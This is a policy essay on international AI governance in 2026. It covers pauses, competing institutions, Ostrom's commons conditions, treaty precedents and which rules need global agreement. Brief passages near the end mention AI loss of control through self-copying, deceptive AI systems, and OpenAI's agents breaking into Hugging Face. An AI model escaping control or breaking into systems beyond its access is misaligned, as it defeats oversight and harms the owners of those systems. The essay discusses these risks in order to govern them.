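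Supporters of one-sided pauses hope that others will follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that rival companies become much more interested in a safety practice when job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Lifland applies the idea to governments and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

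Opponents of a pause argue that it gives rivals time to catch up, and that the most careful developer would then have less influence over what everyone builds. Amodei accepts much of this argument and rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. In August 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in 1987. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. By then both governments wanted to get rid of these weapons, and Washington feared that a collapsing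 Soviet Union would lose control of its arsenal. One-sided restraint seems to work best on a rival that already wants to stop but doubts that the other side will.

Anthropic's delay of two or three days risks little of the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. But a pause this short is also weak evidence of restraint, since a company intent on racing could accept one too. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. A pause that long would give up a great deal if China did not join, so Lifland's case depends on an international deal.

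Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a pause is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called this the key step in making such commitments verifiable. The evaluators could examine the company's computing records. Chinese officials might still doubt evaluators chosen by an American company. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai already interprets Anthropic's safety initiative as part of a strategy to strengthen its market position.

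A conditional pause might persuade more people. Anthropic could offer to wait another six weeks if a named competitor did the same and let evaluators from both countries check both companies' computing records. If the competitor refused, Anthropic could resume training at once. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. American companies might need their government's permission to make such a deal, and a Chinese company would certainly need Beijing's.

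## One world body, rival clubs or many overlapping institutions

If an American and a Chinese company agreed to pause together, someone would have to appoint the evaluators, receive their findings and rule on disputes. A compute limit or a system for recognising certificates would require similar work. Governments could give this work to a single world organisation, to clubs of states that already agree with each other, or to many bodies with overlapping subjects and members.

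Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject and have no authority above them. Polycentric governance means rule by many decision centres that are independent but take account of each other, so a regime complex whose institutions ignore one another is not polycentric.

### The best case for each design

The best argument for a world organisation is that one careless region can undo everyone else's restraint on dangerous open-weight models, and a club cannot make rules for developers outside it. A single body could also lower a compute limit every year as training methods improved, without waiting for several institutions to agree. In 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism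 in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2023 survey of 47 proposals for international AI institutions.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp suggested criteria for judging such proposals in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body does well on political power, because it can stand up to a large state better than a dozen small bodies can. It also does well on efficiency and participation, because governments have fewer meetings to attend. In July 2026, an official following AI diplomacy had to be in Geneva from the 6th to the 10th for three overlapping UN meetings, and in Shanghai from the 17th to the 25th for a world conference and several APEC events. A ministry with two people working on technology will miss most of these events.

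Two criteria count against centralisation. The first is that a central body can be slow and brittle. In 1947, 23 countries finished the first round of postwar tariff cuts in about seven months, but the round that began in 1986 had 123 participants and took more than seven years. AI can change a lot in that time. Seven years ago, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-2, which often failed to produce a coherent page. The second is the trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules deter states from joining and rules acceptable to every state require little.

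A single body's effect on the last two criteria, policy coordination and forum shopping, depends on its design. Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution is likely to give the answer one wants. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed organisation with a coherent set of tasks could be better than a scattered system, but that locking in a bad one could be worse. They expected the scattered system to persist for now and recommended monitoring whether it organised itself.

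Members of a club can cooperate more closely than members of a world body. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect the deepest cooperation on AI among states that already share economic and security ties. Such states can exchange secret test results and keep the benefits of membership to themselves. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled climate agreements and found that free-riding tended to break up voluntary ones, but that a small tariff on goods from non-members could hold a large club together.

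Clubs also reduce the number of negotiating parties, which makes it easier for each to be assured that the others will cooperate. However, they make each side more concerned about whether the other gains more, because two large blocs would have no other partners.

One argument for a regime complex is that nothing else is likely to happen. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also gives three positive reasons. Work on the science, on access and on military uses can proceed at the same time. Governments can choose different partners for each subject. They can also start with declarations and shared habits where a treaty would take years.

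Kerry and colleagues compare a good system of AI governance to the internet, a "network of networks" in which traffic finds another route when one link fails. Overlapping institutions would back each other up, and their successes and failures would serve as natural experiments. But the comparison leaves out the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which all of the internet's independent networks use to exchange routes. AI institutions have no such common rule, so a warning or a test result from one does not automatically reach the others.

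Overlapping institutions also work well for finding standards but poorly for containing dangerous models. Suppose five institutions each have an independent 20% chance of writing an incident form that everyone can use. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. But if safety requires all five to do their part, and each has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that they all succeed is only 33%.

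### What governments had built by late 2026

The Carnegie paper observed in March 2024 that the search for a single institution had already faded. Since then governments have created several new bodies and given older ones work on AI.

| Body | Members | Powers | Main output on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** | All 193 UN members | Discussion only | First session in July 2026, second due in May 2027 |
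| **World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** | 38 founding members, led by China | A council decides and a secretariat carries out its decisions | Founding agreement; promises of training and joint projects |
| **Pax Silica** | 24 signatories in June 2026, led by the United States | Non-binding declaration, with some American funding | Planned trial of shipping records in Panama |
| **G7** | Seven rich democracies, with the EU taking part | Political promises | Code of conduct and reporting framework for developers |
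| **OECD** | 38 mostly rich countries | Recommendations and reviews | AI principles and categories for incidents |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Signatories include the EU, the UK and the US | Binding on states that ratify, but without fines | Treaty text, 2024 |
| **ASEAN** | 11 Southeast Asian states | Voluntary guidance, by consensus | Guide to AI governance and ethics, 2024 |
| **African Union** | 55 states | Strategy, with lawmaking left to members | Continental AI strategy, 2024 |
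| **APEC** | 21 economies, including China, Taiwan and the US | Voluntary commitments | Five-year AI initiative, 2025 |

Of these, only the Council of Europe's convention sets legally binding rules for the use of AI. The World Economic Forum (2024) called it the first binding international agreement meant to align AI with democratic values. The convention requires governments to protect human rights when they use AI, but it lets each state decide how to apply this duty to private companies and excludes national defence. The Biden administration signed it, but the Trump administration is unlikely to seek ratification.

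WAICO is the most ambitious new body. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed at the end of the month. Any state may join. WAICO is independent of the UN, though the agreement commits it to supporting the UN's work (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and a larger role for the UN. In November, China became the first member to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38 (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

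It is unclear what WAICO will do. Xi has promised training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system that uses AI. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly relabels projects China already ran with individual countries. She expects it to do more to help China win votes at the UN and find users for Chinese AI than to write rules. Another contributor, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, gives more weight to its influence on rules, because organisations that train officials and bring governments together gradually shape what counts as good practice.

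*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials and experts speaking at a July meeting on AI cooperation dismissed WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments, with no Western members and few African ones. They were wrong about African membership, since ten of the first 29 signatories were African. Their criticism about commitments is fair so far, though it could also be made of most bodies in the table.

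Pax Silica began in December 2025 as an American effort to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its June summit, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina. The State Department plans to fund a system that records where chips and minerals come from, so that customs officers can clear trusted shipments faster. It plans to try the system first in Panama's ports. Chatham House calls the group a "coalition of capabilities" because it rests on shared interests in supply chains and hardly at all on shared values. Participants at the July meeting complained that the group had no public roadmap. Many signatories mainly wanted to know whether they would keep access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

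The UN's Global Dialogue has the widest membership and the least power. Before the first session it received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session. G7 ministers updated the Hiroshima reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' statements at Évian a month later did not mention it.

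The Carnegie paper named four jobs for a regime complex: scientific understanding, common standards, wider access and collective security. Governments now have two scientific assessments, more than enough principles and several offers of training, but almost nothing for collective security. No body in the table can inspect a data centre or order a response to a runaway model, and the two governments that matter most have kept these questions to their own talks.

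### Members of several bodies and of none

Some states have joined both American and Chinese projects. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed WAICO's agreement three weeks later. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said the next day that WAICO could become a leading institution for the future of AI. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and WAICO's agreement. Kenya belongs to WAICO and to the network of AI institutes, and France invited it to the G7 summit along with Brazil, another WAICO member. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members are in WAICO. Singapore is not, but it has signed Pax Silica.

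These overlaps cause few problems for now, because neither group asks its members to do anything the other forbids. They would cause more if Pax Silica's shipping system required members to exclude Chinese suppliers, or if WAICO adopted Chinese technical standards that American customers would not accept.

The gaps in membership are harder to excuse. Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip but has no seat in the UN. It takes part in APEC under the name Chinese Taipei, and it endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement. Bangladesh, with more than 170 million people, appears to belong to none of these bodies except the UN. In 2024 a UN advisory group examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Some of those 118 have since joined WAICO, but SESEC notes that most of WAICO's members have limited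 technical capabilities, so they may end up adopting whatever China proposes.

### What Washington and Beijing both refuse

Trump rejected global AI rules in Shenzhen, but he objects much less to a deal between two presidents, so he was less at odds with Xi's call for coordination than he sounded. Xi had gone further in July, when he called for shared rules and technical standards. But EconoTimes reports that Trump also described AI as having harmful elements that need careful management, and that, according to China's account, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence".

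Xi's support for common rules has limits too. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model parameters and training methods. The United States has no reason to let other countries constrain companies that it could regulate itself. Both countries would therefore refuse a world body with inspectors. China would probably support a body without inspectors, and the United States would send a junior delegation or stay away.

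Chatham House concludes that serious governance may come only after a crisis, when inaction has become worse than coordination. The Chernobyl treaty followed this pattern, but governments wrote it in five months partly because the IAEA already existed and could host the talks. This is a reason to maintain even weak institutions.

### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied farmers, herders and fishers who had shared water, pasture and fish for generations without a central authority or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight features common to the arrangements that lasted. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) she stressed another, frequent and reliable information about the problem and about who is doing their share.

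| Condition | Do the great powers meet it on AI? |
|---|---|
| **Reliable shared information** | Partly. Scientific panels report regularly, but companies hold much of the evidence |
| **Clear boundaries** | Partly. Large data centres have known owners, but anyone can copy an open-weight model |
| **Rules that suit local conditions** | Mostly. Each region writes its own law |
| **A say for those affected** | Weakly. All UN members can speak, but two governments and a few companies make the main decisions |
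| **Monitoring** | Barely. Intelligence agencies watch, but no agreed monitors do |
| **Graduated penalties** | No. The main penalty is a chip ban, and it does not depend on safety |
| **Cheap ways to settle disputes** | No |
| **Freedom to organise** | Mostly, though American export law reaches into other regions |
| **Layers that fit together** | Partly. Regional bodies feed into the UN, but WAICO and Pax Silica have no link |

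Monitoring took little effort in many of Ostrom's cases. When Spanish farmers took turns drawing water from a canal, the next in line watched the farmer before him, because any extra minute that farmer took reduced his own supply. Rival AI developers cannot see each other's work in this way. The companies that sell chips and rent out data centres see more, but they answer to one side's government, whereas Ostrom's monitors were users themselves or people who answered to users.

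In Japanese villages that shared forests and meadows, penalties started small. Patrols could demand some money and sake from an offender, and the village reserved harsher measures, such as ostracism, for people who persisted. A mild first penalty reminds someone who has lapsed that others are watching, without driving them out. For AI, the equivalent might be a private question, then a notice to all members, then loss of access to shared test data, then suspension of recognised certificates, and finally restrictions on chip supplies. American controls on China began near the severe end of this range. The milder penalties would work only on a power that valued what it stood to lose.

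States have no dedicated court for AI disputes, but trade offers a useful precedent. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. The EU, China and others then set up their own appeals system, which binds only those that join it. This shows that two power centres can accept the same arbitrators without American participation. But AI disputes could require states to show the arbitrators military secrets, which a dispute about steel tariffs does not.

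Ostrom's villagers also had to live beside each other, and most had a state above them that kept disputes from turning violent. She thought the same reasoning could apply at larger scales, but great powers can leave an arrangement more easily than a farmer can leave a shared irrigation system. Judged by her conditions, the regime complex for AI in late 2026 is only beginning to be polycentric, and it is weakest on the conditions that matter most when members distrust each other.

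### The ozone treaty and the climate agreements

Governments have met most of these conditions worldwide at least once. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Monitoring works because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and in 2019 researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and the emissions fell.

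The penalties were also graduated. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, other members restricted where it could export and helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. Members can also tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers if two-thirds of them vote to do so, without a new ratification. A compute limit that had to fall every year would need a similar rule, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to be outvoted.

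Trade measures drew more countries into the Montreal Protocol. From 1990, members stopped buying CFCs from non-members. They later stopped selling CFCs to non-members and banned imports of their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, a large exporter of such goods, joined in 1992. China and India joined after rich members agreed to pay for poorer members to switch to other chemicals. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty. As Scott Barrett has argued, once enough countries had joined, the trade measures made staying outside cost more than complying.

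A non-member that showed it was meeting the limits could be exempted from the ban and trade as if it had joined. American chip controls offer China no such terms, so they cannot give it a reason to adopt safety rules. Members also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The import ban that Trager and colleagues proposed for goods with AI in their supply chains would face the same difficulty.

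The ozone problem was easier in other ways. A small number of companies made most CFCs, substitutes were being developed, and no country expected to gain a military advantage by making more CFCs. In the caution-or-speed model, ozone depletion is a case with a small prize and large shared damage.

Climate agreements have had to choose between broad membership and strict commitments. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every state made a pledge, but each set its own target and none faces a penalty for missing it. The United States has since left twice and rejoined once. The regime complex that the Carnegie paper describes surrounds these treaties with scientific panels, funds, development banks and a coalition of cities.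 Together they have produced a great deal of activity, but emissions are still far above what the targets require.

The EU, acting as a club, has recently added some pressure on other countries to price carbon. In 2026 it began charging importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to prepare for its own carbon market. India and China have attacked the charge as protectionism. Any AI club that used trade measures would face the same complaint.

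### States and regions in the middle

Rivals that will not meet in each other's institutions can sometimes work through a state or regional body that deals with both. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna to study problems common to East and West. Its model of acid rain later helped European governments decide how much each should cut its sulphur emissions. The Reagan administration withdrew government support in the early 1980s, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the US membership, so American scientists could stay.

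Austria gained prestige and an institute from acting as a go-between, and go-betweens on AI can hope for more, including investment from both sides and influence over the rules. Turobov and colleagues argue that ASEAN and the African Union already gain power by hosting the debates, and that dealing with several powers lets them help design rules without joining one technological bloc. They add that in regions with few regulators, training people improves compliance more than threatening them does. WAICO's offer of training is attractive for the same reason, and Western governments would be wrong to dismiss it as publicity while offering less.

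A go-between can carry messages, host meetings, keep contact lists and run tests on models that anyone can download. Singapore does several of these things. It helped run the institutes' joint tests, hosted the scientists behind the *Singapore Consensus*, and has held a regular dialogue with China on digital policy since 2024. It cannot pass on advanced American chips without US permission, and neither the US nor China would trust it with an unreleased model.

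Trust can also be misplaced. For decades, more than a hundred governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, partly because the company was Swiss. In 2020 journalists revealed that the American and West German intelligence services had secretly owned it and rigged its machines. A neutral laboratory for AI would need staff and equipment that both sides could examine, because being based in a neutral country is only weak evidence that a laboratory is neutral.

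A small state stops working with both powers when one makes a large offer on the condition that it drop the other. Suppose ties with A are worth 60 a year to the state and ties with B are worth 40. If A demands exclusivity, the state loses 40 by agreeing and 60 by refusing, so it agrees. The Emirati AI company G42 faced roughly this choice. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese firms, but it gave these up to secure American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The Emirates signed Pax Silica in January 2026.

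Switzerland lost part of its role as a go-between when it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022. Russia said it no longer considered the country neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. Switzerland still represents American interests in Iran, and it is due to host the next world AI summit in 2027. A state can therefore stop being a go-between for one pair of rivals and remain one for another.

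Small states resist pressure better in groups, because a major power can do without one customer more easily than without eleven. ASEAN could in principle tell the United States and China that its members will not accept exclusive terms. But it decides by consensus, and its members have already taken different positions on WAICO and Pax Silica. A more reliable protection for a small state is to be useful to both powers as a go-between, so that each would lose something if the state came under the other's control. So far, however, the two powers have dealt with each other directly on AI, which leaves less for go-betweens to do.

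### Shopping for the weakest rules

Critics of a regime complex object that a government or company can pick whichever institution has the least demanding rules. Other institutions may then relax their rules to keep members. The Carnegie paper warns that rivals such as the United States and China are particularly likely to create alternative bodies that weaken the original ones. In shipping, for example, owners can register a ship in almost any country, and many choose one with low taxes and light supervision, such as Panama or Liberia.

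AI now has few strict international rules for states to escape. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has set safety requirements for models, so a state that chooses one over the other mostly wants money, training or chips. The more immediate danger is that a government joins a weak body and presents its membership as proof that it has dealt with the risks.

Forum shopping can also lead to stronger rules. HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. After years of slow progress in the climate talks, governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol, which already had a fund, trade measures and a record of success. Powerful states can move issues between forums most easily, and they do so for their own purposes. In the 1980s the United States and its allies moved negotiations on patents and copyright from a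 UN agency, where developing countries had the votes, to the trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return. The resulting rules were much stricter, and many poorer countries still resent them.

Port inspections partly make up for lax ship registries. Since 1982, European port authorities have inspected foreign ships under a joint agreement. They publish a ranking of countries of registry by safety record, inspect ships from poorly ranked countries more often, and can ban a ship after repeated detentions. China, Japan and Russia belong to a similar arrangement in the Asia-Pacific. An owner can still choose a lax registry, but the ship has to meet the safety standards of the ports where it trades.

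Regions could treat AI services the way ports treat foreign ships. They could check any service, regardless of where its developer is based or which club its government has joined, and check services from countries with weak supervision more often. They could share the results even if their laws differed. The method would be much weaker for open-weight models, because people can download and run them without using a service that regulators could check.

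## What a divided world must agree on and what it can leave to each region

Regions give up some autonomy on every subject they handle jointly, and negotiating takes officials' time. Some writers therefore think regions should handle very little jointly, and see their separation as an advantage worth protecting.

### The case for separate centres

Their argument has four premises:

1. Regions have different values, so any single set of rules would be wrong for many people.
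2. Nobody knows yet which AI rules work, and regions that try different ones can learn from each other.
3. If one centre makes a terrible mistake, the others survive it.
4. No person, company or AI system can capture every centre at once.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* bases its argument mainly on differences between regions. It describes 2025 as the year when hopes for common world rules gave way to separate rules, and it predicts that governance will develop where organisations use AI, such as in banks deciding on loans or cities choosing investments. A loan refused in Jakarta rarely affects anyone in Frankfurt, so Indonesia and Germany can each decide what a fair refusal is. But the article sets aside chips and data centres, and its examples are nearly all local. People within a region also disagree about values,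 and when a government censors its critics, leaving speech rules to the region lets that government continue.

The argument from experiments is stronger. Governments that act early on AI may lock in useless rules, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Regions that act at different times spread this risk, and they can learn from each other if someone compares the results.

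Drug regulation shows how separate regions can survive one region's mistake and learn from it. A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957, and the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had very few cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for more evidence and never approved the drug. Congress then tightened American drug law in 1962. A single world drug agency that allowed the sale, as West Germany did, would have exposed many more American families.

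The online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* focuses on the risk of capture. It argues that an organisation with ultimate power over AI would attract ruthless people, and that rivals might attack first if they saw it about to win. It also argues that a single organisation would put less effort into catching a deceptive AI system than many independent testers would. Its claim that centralised rule has been associated with totalitarianism and genocide is less convincing, because Hitler and Stalin each ruled one state among many. Separate centres of power protect the rest of the world when one government is captured, but not the people living under that government.

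*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) therefore proposes dividing power inside each country too, with checks and balances among citizens, the state, companies and the most powerful AI systems. The design assumes a liberal democracy, so it offers little to people in other kinds of state.

The essay's alternative to many centres is, at its most extreme, one world authority controlling a single superintelligent system. A treaty on two or three dangers would not create anything like that. The essay also lists serious risks of having many centres, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons, and says these are hard to weigh against the risks of centralization.

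### A path that relies on defence

Separation would be safer if each region could protect itself. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to speed up technology but favour the kinds that defend over the kinds that harm. The term is short for decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that funds research on emerging technology, made this idea one of two scenarios in its AI Pathways project. In the other scenario, people get many of the benefits of AGI from "Tool AI", powerful systems with limited ability to act on their own. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviews with Buterin and others.

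*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives seL4, the core of an operating system, as an example of defensive technology. seL4's designers proved mathematically that the system's parts stay isolated from each other. Each part gets only the access it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one gains little. Systems built on seL4 withstood hackers in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency.

Neither scenario is a forecast. A reader of the Foresight Institute's announcement objected that batteries able to store days of electricity are still too expensive and that most scientists would rather specialise, so communities may not want to supply as much for themselves as the decentralised scenario supposes. The Tool AI scenario would probably need more coordination than the decentralised one, because a region that kept to tools would be tempted to switch to agents if a rival's agents did much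 better. The decentralised scenario depends on defence keeping up with attack. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. In biology, a defender may need months to make a vaccine against a pathogen that an attacker can release in a day.

### The case against separate centres

Critics of separation reply that harm crosses borders, companies move to lax places, competition shortens testing and duplicated systems waste money.

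Thalidomide harmed only the families who took it, but a virus designed with AI might spread from one region to others. Having several centres makes it less likely that all of them fail but more likely that at least one does, as the earlier example of five regions showed. That trade-off is good when the harm from a failure stays within one region and bad when a single failure can harm everyone.

Companies sometimes move to avoid strict rules. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021 and collapsed fourteen months later, owing billions of dollars to customers around the world. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite warnings from industry that the cost of complying with AI rules will drive development elsewhere. Companies that want looser rules have a reason to exaggerate this risk. A frontier developer is hard to move because it needs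 enormous data centres and thousands of skilled staff, and California's 2025 law has not driven OpenAI or Anthropic out of San Francisco. But a small firm that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model needs little more than a rented server, so it can move as easily as FTX did. Places with loose rules are therefore more likely to attract misuse of existing models than the training of new ones.

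Bengio and colleagues find that the pace of AI development can push companies to put speed before risk management. Common rules would only partly relieve this pressure. Aviation had shared minimum standards, but Boeing was still in a hurry when it committed to the 737 MAX in 2011, soon after American Airlines ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Companies within a single region also race each other.

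Duplication is the most ordinary of the four complaints. *Position* (2026), which argues for shared technical standards, notes that one jurisdiction may rate an AI system as low risk while another rates it as high risk, so the developer has to pay for two assessments. It also warns that common standards can shut out small companies and poorer countries unless they are open and cheap to follow.

### What fragmentation costs

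Economists have estimated the cost of fragmentation with several kinds of model. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) covers barriers to trade and finance in general. The consultancy NERA did the modelling for the report, entering tariffs as direct shocks and treating investment limits and exclusion from payment systems as productivity losses.

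The OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* covers rules on sending data abroad. According to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, it combined a business questionnaire with statistical estimates and a World Trade Organization trade model.

*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) models investment in AI. In the model, households pay an extra cost to hold foreign bonds, even those of a fully aligned country. This cost rises with the square of the amount held and linearly with the political distance between the two countries. As that distance grows, less capital crosses the border and AI equipment becomes more expensive. Firms can borrow only against capital they already own, so they invest less and hire fewer people. The losses grow faster than the political distance. Countries behind in AI lose most because they need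 foreign capital to catch up, and poor households lose more than rich ones because they depend on wages and have few savings.

| Study | Scenario | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| **World Economic Forum** | Barriers already in place | $213–307 billion a year |
| | Worst case | 6.4% of world output; 10.7% for countries outside the main blocs |
| **OECD** | Data rules split along the lines of political blocs | More than 1% of world output |
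| | Every economy restricts its data flows | 4.5% of world output |
| | No economy regulates its data flows | Nearly 1% of world output |

These figures overlap and measure different things, so they can't be added up. They also depend heavily on assumptions. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) earlier estimated that trade fragmentation could cost from 0.2% to 7% of world output, RTTNews reported. The results of Toledo and Montes-Rojas are most sensitive to how easily AI can replace human labour, which nobody knows yet. None of the estimates in the table includes the cost of an epidemic that a common rule might prevent, or the value of the security a region gains by not depending on a rival.

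Poorer countries would also lose a lot if they were cut off from the gains of AI. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, expect AI to add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual income growth over the next decade, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly can still import cheaper goods and services from faster adopters and learn from them, though they will lose export markets if they never catch up. In scenarios published by eTrade for all, low-income economies gain 15% of output if they catch up in technology and 8% if they don't.

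The estimates are stronger evidence against cutting links than against having different laws. In the OECD's model, removing all rules on data flows makes trade cheaper but reduces trust so much that output falls. World output would rise by 1.77% if every economy combined open flows with safeguards, which don't have to be identical.

### A test for the common core

Bengio and colleagues accept parts of both cases. They write that without strong coordination, it is harder to deal with harm that crosses borders, companies that relocate to avoid rules, uneven capacity among governments, and incompatible standards. They also write that coordination limits sovereignty and experimentation, requires long negotiations, and leaves countries less room to fit rules to their own culture and institutions. They leave open where coordination is worth these drawbacks.

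One solution is for every region to accept a small core of common rules and decide everything else for itself. The common rules should cover a danger if harm from one region reaches others and they can neither stop it at the border nor undo it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that coordination should extend as far as the side effects do, because otherwise nobody can control them. This is the reason to require agreement only where harm reaches other regions. If a region can stop the harm at its border, it can protect its people without telling its neighbour what to do. If the damage is reversible, regions can try different rules and correct their mistakes. The benefits of separation disappear when harm reaches other regions, cannot be stopped at the border and cannot be reversed, because one region's failed experiment then permanently harms the others.

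*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* uses a wider test, judging nine policy areas by the same four problems that Bengio and colleagues list. It finds strong benefits from international work on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, the origin of AI-made content and the oversight of companies that supply compute. The benefits are lower or mixed for privacy, the origin of data, chip distribution and bias. The list is longer partly because it includes subjects where common rules are convenient but not essential, such as a shared label for AI-made images.

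| Case | Reaches other regions? | Can they stop it at the border? | Can they undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Help with biological weapons** | Yes, if the disease is contagious | Rarely | No | Common core |
| **Loss of control over an AI system** | Yes, if it can copy itself | Probably not | Perhaps not | Common core |
| **Cyberattack tools** | Yes | Partly | Often | Unclear |
| **Privacy** | When data crosses the border | Mostly | Often not | Each region |
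| **Political speech** | Yes | Only by censorship | Sometimes | Each region, with difficulty |
| **Labour protection** | Through trade | Partly | Mostly, with money | Each region |

Biological weapons are the clearest case for a shared rule. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. New Zealand kept Covid-19 almost entirely out for more than a year, but only by closing its borders, which few countries could do for as long. "Cannot stop it at the border" therefore has to include threats that countries could stop only with measures they can't sustain. The core rule could be that no region lets anyone supply a model that substantially helps people make a contagious weapon. Each region could still choose how to prevent this, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data or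 by restricting who can use the model.

Loss of control also belongs in the core if it is possible at all, and governments disagree about how likely it is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for it. The UN's scientific panel was more worried by September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The test sets no minimum probability, so a government that thinks the danger is remote can accept the reasoning and still refuse to pay for precautions. It might at least agree to cheap ones, such as reporting escapes and rehearsing shutdowns.

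The test gives a mixed result for cyberattack tools. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released a destructive program, NotPetya, through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread worldwide and did about $10 billion of damage by an American estimate, but the shipping company Maersk rebuilt most of its network in about ten days. Defenders also need many of the same tools as attackers. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability that is equally useful for repairing it. Regions might put self-spreading attack programs in the core, since their makers cannot control where they go, and leave other tools to national law. Governments with their own stocks of cyber weapons would probably resist even that limit.

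Nobody can take back a medical record once it is on the internet, so privacy meets the condition about irreversible harm. But a region can set conditions for sending its residents' records abroad, as the EU does, without requiring other regions to adopt its privacy law.

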